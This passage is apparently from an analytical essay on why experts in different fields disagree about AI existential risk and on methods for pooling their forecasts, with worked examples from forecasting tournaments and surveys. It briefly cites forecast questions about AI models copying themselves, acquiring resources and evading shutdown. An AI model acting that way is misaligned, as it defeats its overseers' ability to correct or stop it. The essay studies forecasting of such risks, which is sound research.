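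Training could easily influence which comparison people choose. Economists study how technologies spread, while biologists know more about extinction. Economists who expected AI to have modest economic effects often cited electricity and personal computers. But knowing more about a comparison doesn't necessarily make someone more worried. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived. In the 2022 tournament, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave estimates close to those of AI experts. We would expect a wider gap if the comparisons experts favour in each field had a large effect.

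### How much proof people want

The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, such as instrumental convergence. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. If evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If evaluators found no such abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%.

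This was one of the best questions the project found for bringing the groups together, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of that change would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if the finding never emerged, since the sceptics already thought the finding very unlikely.

The groups also disagreed about whose judgment counts as evidence. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said such a change wouldn't affect their forecasts at all. The sceptics would have learned most from other superforecasters becoming worried. Academic fields could keep disagreeing in the same way if researchers, such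 as economists and computer scientists, mainly trust others in their own field.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the two groups reason differently, but list professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible reasons. The side someone takes in the debate may also matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that people who predict a break with history need a theory to explain why the future will be different, while sceptics can point to the past. The concerned group might therefore rely on theory when discussing AI but not when discussing other subjects.

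Explanations based on training are also easy to invent for any result. Field quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach based on existing systems with a philosophical approach that takes thought experiments about very advanced systems seriously. This contrast suggests that philosophers should be more receptive to theoretical arguments about alignment. Another reader of the institute's announcement wondered whether studying philosophy has the opposite effect, because philosophers see so many plausible arguments fail to persuade their colleagues. Without data on how philosophers' views change during their studies, we can't say which effect is stronger.

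### Scientists and nuclear waste

Researchers have compared disciplines more directly on older risks. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) examined the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and wanted stricter environmental management.

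*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) appears to describe the same survey. The researchers wrote to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, chosen at random from its physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering sections. Two-thirds replied. The researchers sampled every field in the same way and used the same questionnaire for all of them, so this survey compares disciplines more cleanly than any of the AI surveys does.

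The differences between fields were statistically significant but may have been small. If the sample contained 300 life scientists and 700 others, for instance, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations would be significant. Part of the disagreement was about values. Life scientists strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented to them, and someone can hold that view without thinking an accident is more likely. A survey that asks how "serious" or "acceptable" AI risk is would also mix values with probability estimates.

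Regardless of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. This could be an effect of the workplace or of who chooses to work there. In 2023, however, AI researchers in universities and industry gave the same median estimate of extinction risk.

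Politics is another possible explanation for differences between fields. Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups worried about new technologies partly because they were critical of American society. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology helped predict how state legislators saw the risks of nuclear waste, but not how scientists did. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values do influence scientists, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Nobody has experience aligning AI systems far more capable than people, so values may affect scientists' judgments about alignment more than they affected judgments about nuclear waste.

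The nuclear survey shows that scientists from different fields can disagree about a risk when they answer the same questions. But they answered only once, after they had chosen their fields. People who care about living things may be more likely to study biology, and they might have worried about nuclear waste before they began their training.

### Economists, natural scientists and climate damage

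For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about how much economic damage global warming might do. Respondents gave probabilities for several scenarios. The range of estimates was enormous, and so was the difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists. With only 19 people, a few unusual answers could have greatly changed either group's average.

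The two fields may have been thinking about different kinds of damage. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a strongly critical review, says that economists' estimates typically assume the climate will not pass any tipping points before 2100. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, changes drastically. Climate scientists had warned that several parts of the system could pass tipping points this century.

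According to the review, economists knew about this research, and Nordhaus cited the climate scientists' paper as a reason for leaving tipping points out of estimates of economic damage. Readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same paper if they disagree about when a forecast should include a possible disaster. AI researchers who know the arguments about instrumental convergence could disagree about alignment for a similar reason.

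Later surveys suggest that economists' views changed. Howard and Sylvan (2016) contacted all 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in a highly ranked economics or environmental economics journal since 1994. The 365 who replied predicted, on average, much greater damage than the experts surveyed in the 1990s had. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) then invited 2,169 economists to a similar survey, and 738 responded. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, a summary of the results, describes economists as increasingly alarmed, even compared with five years earlier.

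Economists' training probably changed less over this period than the evidence about the climate did, so a fixed habit of the discipline can't easily explain the rise. But the later surveys covered economists who had published on climate change, and they may never have shared the views of the mainstream economists in Nordhaus's study. The surveys also left out natural scientists, so they don't show whether the gap between the fields closed. They are still a reason not to assume that a difference between fields over AI in one year is permanent, especially since AI is changing much faster than the climate.

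### Separating training from selection

Following students over time would show whether they already disagreed when they chose their subjects. Researchers could ask students in their first week, and again when they graduate, how hard alignment is. The table shows invented results for the share who answer "very hard".

| Students | First week | Graduation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
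| Economics | 25% | 40% | +15 points |

A survey of graduates alone would find philosophers more pessimistic by ten points, and it would be tempting to credit their training. But they were already 15 points more pessimistic when they arrived. News about AI could have affected both groups, so the useful comparison is between the two changes:

Effect of studying philosophy rather than economics = 10 − 15 = −5 points

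In this example, studying philosophy made students slightly less pessimistic than studying economics would have. The calculation assumes that the two groups' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which could be wrong if philosophy students also read more about AI in their spare time. Researchers would also have to track students who drop out or change subjects, because those who leave may differ from those who stay.

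A lottery would avoid that assumption. If too many students apply for a course on AI safety, the university could choose among them at random, and researchers could later survey those who got in and those who didn't. Both groups would have wanted to take the course, so any difference beyond chance should come from being offered a place. Researchers would need about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who think alignment is very hard. This would test the effect of one course rather than a whole degree.

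Field's experiment shows that researchers can also randomise shorter exposure to arguments. A larger version could recruit people from several fields, include arguments against AI risk as well as for it, and ask the same questions again six months later. It could also test the effect of comparisons by telling half the participants about the extinction of large mammals and the other half about the slow spread of electricity. If economists and biologists responded differently to the same text, they might be applying different standards of proof, or they might have known different things beforehand.

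The 2023 project with sceptics and concerned participants would also have benefited from a randomly chosen comparison group. The organisers could have recruited twice as many people and asked half of them only to make one forecast in April and another in May. That half would have seen the same news about GPT-4 without taking part in the debates, so comparing the two groups would have shown how much of the small change in forecasts came from the arguments.

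## How to combine judgments from different fields

A government that wants a single estimate of AI risk has to decide how to weight and average the fields' answers. For the four groups in the 2022 tournament, the usual methods give a chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of between 1.6% and 2.5%. The groups' own medians vary more, from 0.38% to 4.75%. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and no field has a track record on alignment. A government will often learn more by asking each field about the part of the problem it knows and keeping the answers separate.

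### Whose answers count

The overall average in Müller and Bostrom's survey depends on how much weight each group gets. The average estimated chance of an existential catastrophe was 18% among people from the philosophy conference, 24% among people from the AGI conferences, 6% among members of the Greek association and 8% among the most-cited authors.

| What counts equally | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | Most-cited authors | Overall average |
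|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 25% | 42% | 15% | 17% | **17%** |
| Each group | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | **14%** |
| Each person invited | 16% | 20% | 46% | 18% | **12%** |

Counting each answer equally gives the most weight here to the AGI conferences, which had the highest response rate. Equal counting would be reasonable if everyone had been equally likely to reply.

Counting each group equally treats the four groups as separate and equally well-informed points of view. The result depends on how respondents are grouped. Müller and Bostrom thought the Greek association looked very similar to the most-cited authors, and merging those two groups would raise the overall average from 14% to 16%.

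Weighting each group by the number of people invited corrects for different response rates only if those who didn't reply would have answered like their colleagues who did. It also gives some answers much more weight than others. The 26 replies from Greece represent 250 people, so each counts about six times as much as a reply from the AGI conferences. With such uneven weights, the 170 answers give an estimate only about as precise as 97 equally weighted answers would.

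None of these rules takes account of how much anyone knows. Weighting by number of people makes sense for describing opinion, such as what AI researchers as a whole believe. It makes less sense for estimating the risk from AI, which would stay the same if universities trained twice as many economists. Weights for estimating risk should depend on how accurate people are likely to be and how far their mistakes overlap.

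The weight given to each group matters only when the groups disagree. Murphy and colleagues' panel has 119 policy staff and 68 economists, but the groups' forecasts of AI progress are so similar that reweighting them would change the combined forecast little.

### Three ways to average

The four groups in the 2022 tournament gave medians of 3% (AI experts), 2% (experts on other risks), 4.75% (general existential-risk experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters). The simplest way to pool them is the mean:

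p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 2.5%. So does the median, which for four numbers is halfway between the middle two.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)  and  p = o / (1 + o)

The four groups' odds are 0.0309, 0.0204, 0.0499 and 0.0038. The fourth root of their product is 0.0186, which is a probability of 1.8%.

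The best argument for the mean is that it fits decisions about expected losses. If a minister thinks that one of the four groups is right but has no idea which, the minister's own probability should be the mean of the groups' probabilities. Means also add up to 100% across a set of scenarios, but medians may not. Suppose three forecasters divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress, and answer 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 70%. Murphy and colleagues report means for their questions about scenarios for this reason, although they use medians almost everywhere else. Grace and colleagues also used a mean for dates, fitting a curve to each researcher's three answers about when a milestone would arrive and then averaging the curves.

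The argument for using the median is that one careless or extreme answer hardly affects it. The table shows what would happen if one group in the tournament had given a very different figure.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual medians | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| General experts say 90% instead of 4.75% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters say one in a million instead of 0.38% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.24% |

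The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. It gives the same answer whether we pool judgments before or after updating on new evidence. Ines and Jonas began with odds of 1 to 101 and 1 to 2, then saw an experiment that tripled both. Pooling their odds gives a probability of 17% whether we pool before or after tripling. Averaging their probabilities gives 38% if we average before updating on the experiment and 31% if we average afterwards.

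The bottom row of the table shows its weakness. A single very low answer can greatly lower the combined estimate, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero whatever everyone else thinks. Grilo found seven zeros among the tournament's 163 forecasts of extinction from AI. Grilo left them out when comparing different averages of the forecasts, but this also removes the most sceptical people.

Some forecasters go further and push the pooled figure away from 50%, which they call extremising. If several people have different evidence pointing the same way, each will be too cautious alone, so their combined forecast should be more confident than their average. Metaculus, a forecasting website, extremises one of its combined forecasts and also accounts for people's past performance. Raising the tournament's pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would cut 1.8% to about 0.25%. This adjustment would be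 a mistake if the groups had mostly read the same arguments, because it would count the same evidence several times.

The choice between the three averages makes little difference for these four medians, but it matters far more when opinion falls into two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%. The mean of the two is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, so the combined estimate depends mainly on the choice of formula.

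The AI experts' 3% is already a summary, the median of 29 forecasts, most of which lay between 0.1% and near certainty. Pooling the four groups' medians can't recover the high estimates that dropped out when the organisers summarised each group.

### Sixty people with the same blind spot

Pooling judgments works because some people estimate too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out, but any errors they share remain. If every economist on a panel relies on the same study of how slowly electricity spread, and that study is a poor guide to AI, adding more economists who rely on it won't correct the error.

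Let *r* be the correlation between two people's errors, from 0 if their mistakes are unrelated to 1 if they always make the same one. If each person's error has a variance of σ², the variance of the average error of *n* people is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With *m* people whose errors are unrelated, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that *n* people are worth:

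m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 60 people and a correlation (r) of 0.3, this is 60 / 18.7, or the equivalent of about 3.2 independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that adding more people can never raise this number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

Adding judgments from another field can overcome that limit if people in that field make different mistakes. Suppose everyone is equally accurate on their own, and the correlation between two people's errors is 0.3 within a field but only 0.1 across fields.

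| Who answers | Worth how many independent judges |
|---|---|
| 60 people from one field | 3.2 |
| 120 people from one field | 3.3 |
| 60 people from one field and 1 from another | 3.7 |
| 60 people from each of two fields | 4.9 |
| 15 people from each of four fields | 6.2 |

One outsider adds more to a combined judgment than another 60 colleagues do, provided the outsider's answer gets about 19% of the weight. If all 61 answers counted equally, the outsider would make almost no difference. This is the best argument for giving a small field more weight than its share of the answers.

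The gain disappears if people in different fields share mistakes as much as colleagues do. It also shrinks if the second field is less accurate. If its members' errors had twice the variance, adding 60 of its members and giving the two fields equal weight would be no better than doubling the number of people from the first field. The minister would have to give the second field less weight to benefit from it.

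Nobody can measure *r* for alignment, because that would require knowing the right answer. But the 2022 tournament gives some reason to think its expert groups shared errors. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others.

If the three expert groups are one community, they shouldn't get three-quarters of the weight. Averaging their medians gives 3.25%, and averaging that with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.8%, compared with 2.5% when all four groups are weighted equally. Weighting the groups by number of participants gives 1.6%, because more than half of the participants were superforecasters. But superforecasters talk to each other a lot and may share errors too, so weighting by participants isn't clearly an improvement.

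### Weighting people by their record

A government could test individual experts instead of deciding which fields to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out the best-known method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before the experts answer the main question, they answer test questions on the same subject. The organisers know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers that they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and middle numbers, nine between the middle and highest numbers, and one above the highest.

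| | Below the 5% number | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Kofi | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. To calculate it, Cooke compares the share of true values in each range (*sᵢ*) with the expected share (*pᵢ*):

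I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With *N* questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*. Lena's score is tiny because her ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 true values but contained only 8.

Cooke then weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by a second score for how narrow their ranges are. The second score is needed because anyone can capture the true value by giving a very wide range. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The final forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

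Under this approach, an economist who does well on the test gets more weight than a computer scientist who does badly, and nobody has to rank the two fields. It also avoids assuming that people who build AI are good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's progress.

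### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Kučinskas and colleagues (2025) scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
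|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Pooling their forecasts therefore wouldn't have fixed the error. The average of the two groups' averages is only 17%.

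One simple way to weight the two groups' judgments is to compare the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. If we treat the four questions as unrelated and multiply the probabilities, the experts gave the results 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the questions were probably related, because people who underestimated a language model's mathematics probably underestimated its reading too. If we count the four results as a single surprise, the ratio is only about three.

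The combined estimate depends on how much weight each group gets. If the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are weighted equally, the average is 1.7%. Weighting the AI experts three to one raises it to 2.3%, and weighting them 65 to one raises it to almost 3%.

A fair comparison should also include questions outside AI, such as those on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI, where change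 was fast, and less accurate on green technology, where it was slow. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

These results support pooling forecasts more than relying on any one group. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, a far larger improvement than picking the best group would give. Members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, so forecasters' knowledge still matters. Even the pooled forecasts were no more accurate than simply extending the current trend.

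More recent forecasts of AI progress have also looked too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the best AI managed 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

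Superforecasters may also have gone from expecting slower AI progress than experts to expecting faster progress. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. Weights based on the 2022 forecasts would therefore penalise superforecasters for a view many of them seem to have given up.

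### A forecast about the Millennium Prize

The panel's forecast about mathematics shows how hard it can be to say who was right. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

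A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and that it shows the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI, followed in November.

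These results don't settle the panel's question, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. A solution from the autumn of 2026 can't meet those conditions before the autumn of 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication.

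Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because of these rules, but he gave 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He put a lot of weight on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought other forecasters might have given lower figures for 2030 because they had missed that remark or worried more about the rules.

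The panel's 20% could reflect either of two very different forecasts. Someone who didn't expect AI to solve such a problem for decades was badly wrong about AI, but someone who expected a solution in 2027 and thought the institute would take until 2032 to recognise it may turn out to be right about both. If the institute recognises a solution by the deadline, a standard score that squares the error will give the panel a penalty of 0.64 and Mayland 0.36. If recognition comes a year late, the penalties will be 0.04 and 0.16, and Mayland will look like the worse forecaster.

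The institute has much more time to act by 2040, so the panel's forecast for that year better reflects what people expected from AI. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. After the events of 2026, the lowest quarter's judgments should probably get less weight on questions about AI's mathematical ability.

### Does accuracy about progress earn weight on alignment?

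Accuracy about AI progress should count for a lot in estimating when highly capable AI will arrive, but for much less in estimating how hard it will be to align. Cooke's method relies on test questions that resemble the question of interest, and a reading test has little in common with the problem of getting a system to pursue the right goal.

A group's record of forecasting AI progress deserves some weight for two reasons. First, people who forecast progress well may have good judgment in general. Second, if someone thought AI was safe because they expected progress to stall, faster progress undermines their argument. This second reason probably applies to some superforecasters, since many of them suspected in 2022 that recent advances were hype. It doesn't apply to someone who expected rapid progress but thought developers would correct misbehaving systems along the way.

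The tournament gives little support to the idea that general judgment carries over, because accuracy on its short-run questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risks. But this isn't strong evidence against the idea, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and forecasters can be accurate over two years for reasons that don't help over eighty. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that a few forecasters and groups with outstanding records elsewhere gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and could have been chosen in a biased way.

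Testing people on alignment itself would be better, and some suitable questions already exist. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. In the same year the sceptics gave a 1% chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and the concerned participants gave 25%. If evaluators reach that conclusion, the concerned group will have done much better, having given it 25 times the probability. If evaluators don't, the sceptics will have done only slightly better, having given that outcome 99% when the concerned group gave it 75%.

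Forecasts of safety test results are about systems that people can still study and switch off. Someone could predict every result up to 2030 correctly and still be wrong about systems far more capable than people. A good forecasting record would justify giving that person's judgment more weight on the next few years of alignment research, and somewhat more on what comes after.

### Asking each field about the part it knows

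Pooling estimates of overall risk requires people to judge questions outside their field. An economist has to guess how hard it is to train an AI system, and an AI researcher has to guess how governments will behave in a crisis. The alternative is to estimate separately whether advanced AI will arrive, whether it will be misaligned and whether disaster will follow, and to ask people mainly about the part they study.

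Suppose Mina studies AI progress and Noor studies how to control AI systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that misalignment always leads to disaster.

| | Arrival | Misalignment, given arrival | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Noor | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average of each part | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Each on her own subject | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Mina and Noor both estimate the overall risk at 9%, so every way of pooling their final answers gives 9%. But the risk is 81% if each is right about her own subject, and 1% if each is right only about the other's. Their agreement is a coincidence, and a survey that collected only final numbers would make it look like a consensus.

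A government could divide the work roughly like this:

- AI researchers and forecasters with good records on AI would estimate when highly capable systems will arrive.
- People who train, test and try to control such systems would estimate how likely misalignment is, for a described system and a stated amount of effort.
- Economists would estimate how quickly companies will put the systems to use and how strong the pressure to cut corners will be.
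- Security researchers, biologists and specialists in government would estimate how much harm a misaligned system could do before people stopped it.

The groups have to make the same assumptions about the earlier steps, or their estimates can't be combined. If the AI researchers imagine a system that writes software and the biologists imagine one that runs a laboratory, multiplying their estimates gives a meaningless result. The estimates can also depend on each other. If advanced AI arrives early, there is less time to solve alignment, so the people who estimate misalignment should give separate answers for early and late arrival.

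The second group is the hardest to choose. Many of the people who know most about misalignment chose the subject because they were worried about it, and no one has a track record of judging systems that don't yet exist. It would be sensible to put that question to several groups, including engineers who don't work on safety, and report their answers side by side.

The Forecasting Research Institute has partly followed this approach by asking its panel about catastrophe separately for slow and rapid progress. The panel's median estimates for 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Readers can weight these by how likely they think each scenario is, so someone who thinks the two are equally likely gets an overall risk of 6%. A minister who comes to expect faster progress can change the weights without asking the panel about catastrophe again.

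### When to report the disagreement

Whether a disagreement matters depends on what someone has to decide. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

Suppose a safety programme would cut that risk by one-hundredth of its size, for instance from 12% to 11.88%. If we value each of 800 million lives at $1 million and ignore all other harm, the catastrophe would cost $800 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if:

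risk × 1% × $800 trillion > cost of the programme

| Cost of the programme | Worth it if the risk is above | AI experts (12%) | Superforecasters (2.13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| $400 billion | 5% | Yes | No |
| $1.6 trillion | 20% | No | No |

The minister can decide on the cheapest and most expensive programmes without knowing which group is right, but the decision on the $400 billion programme depends on which group the minister believes. The mean of the two estimates is 7%, which favours the programme, and the geometric mean of odds gives just over 5%, which barely favours it. An adviser who reported only one of these averages would hide the disagreement that the decision depends on. The minister should see both estimates and the reasons for them, and might also pay for research that could show which is closer to the truth.

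The tournament shows that people can disagree about a probability but agree about what to do. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. Hadshar reports that they agreed less about how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on these risks. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. A minister adding a small amount to existing budgets may therefore not need to resolve the dispute about AI, but one designing the whole budget might.

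### Objections to a single probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a probability needs some basis, such as a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory. In their view, forecasts of extinction from AI have neither, so they are guesses, and pooling many guesses doesn't produce a measurement. Narayanan is also one of Murphy and colleagues' coauthors on the panel. Most of the panel's early questions were about things people can later count, such as driverless taxi rides.

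A common reply is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody writes them down. A minister who values lives as in the example above and turns down the $400 billion programme because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 5%. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it, which is a good reason to state a probability but not to treat it as precise. When experts disagree as much as they do about AI, a range or a break-even point often conveys the uncertainty better than a figure such as 2.5%.

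Another objection is that a pooled number hides how much people disagree. Across the questions on which Murphy and colleagues' panel could express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation and forecasters' own uncertainty for 49%. A single median leaves out both. Organisers can publish the spread next to the pooled figure, as Murphy and colleagues do, but journalists and officials tend to repeat only the single number, so it helps to put the spread in the same sentence.

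Pooling can also produce a view that nobody holds. If half of a panel thinks misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone and the other half thinks this is practically impossible, the mean is about 50%, and no one on the panel can explain why it should be 50%. That may still be the right number for deciding how much to spend on protection. It is much less useful for deciding what kind of protection to buy, because that depends on how the disaster would happen. For that, a minister needs the worried half's account of what would go wrong and the other half's reasons for thinking it wouldn't.
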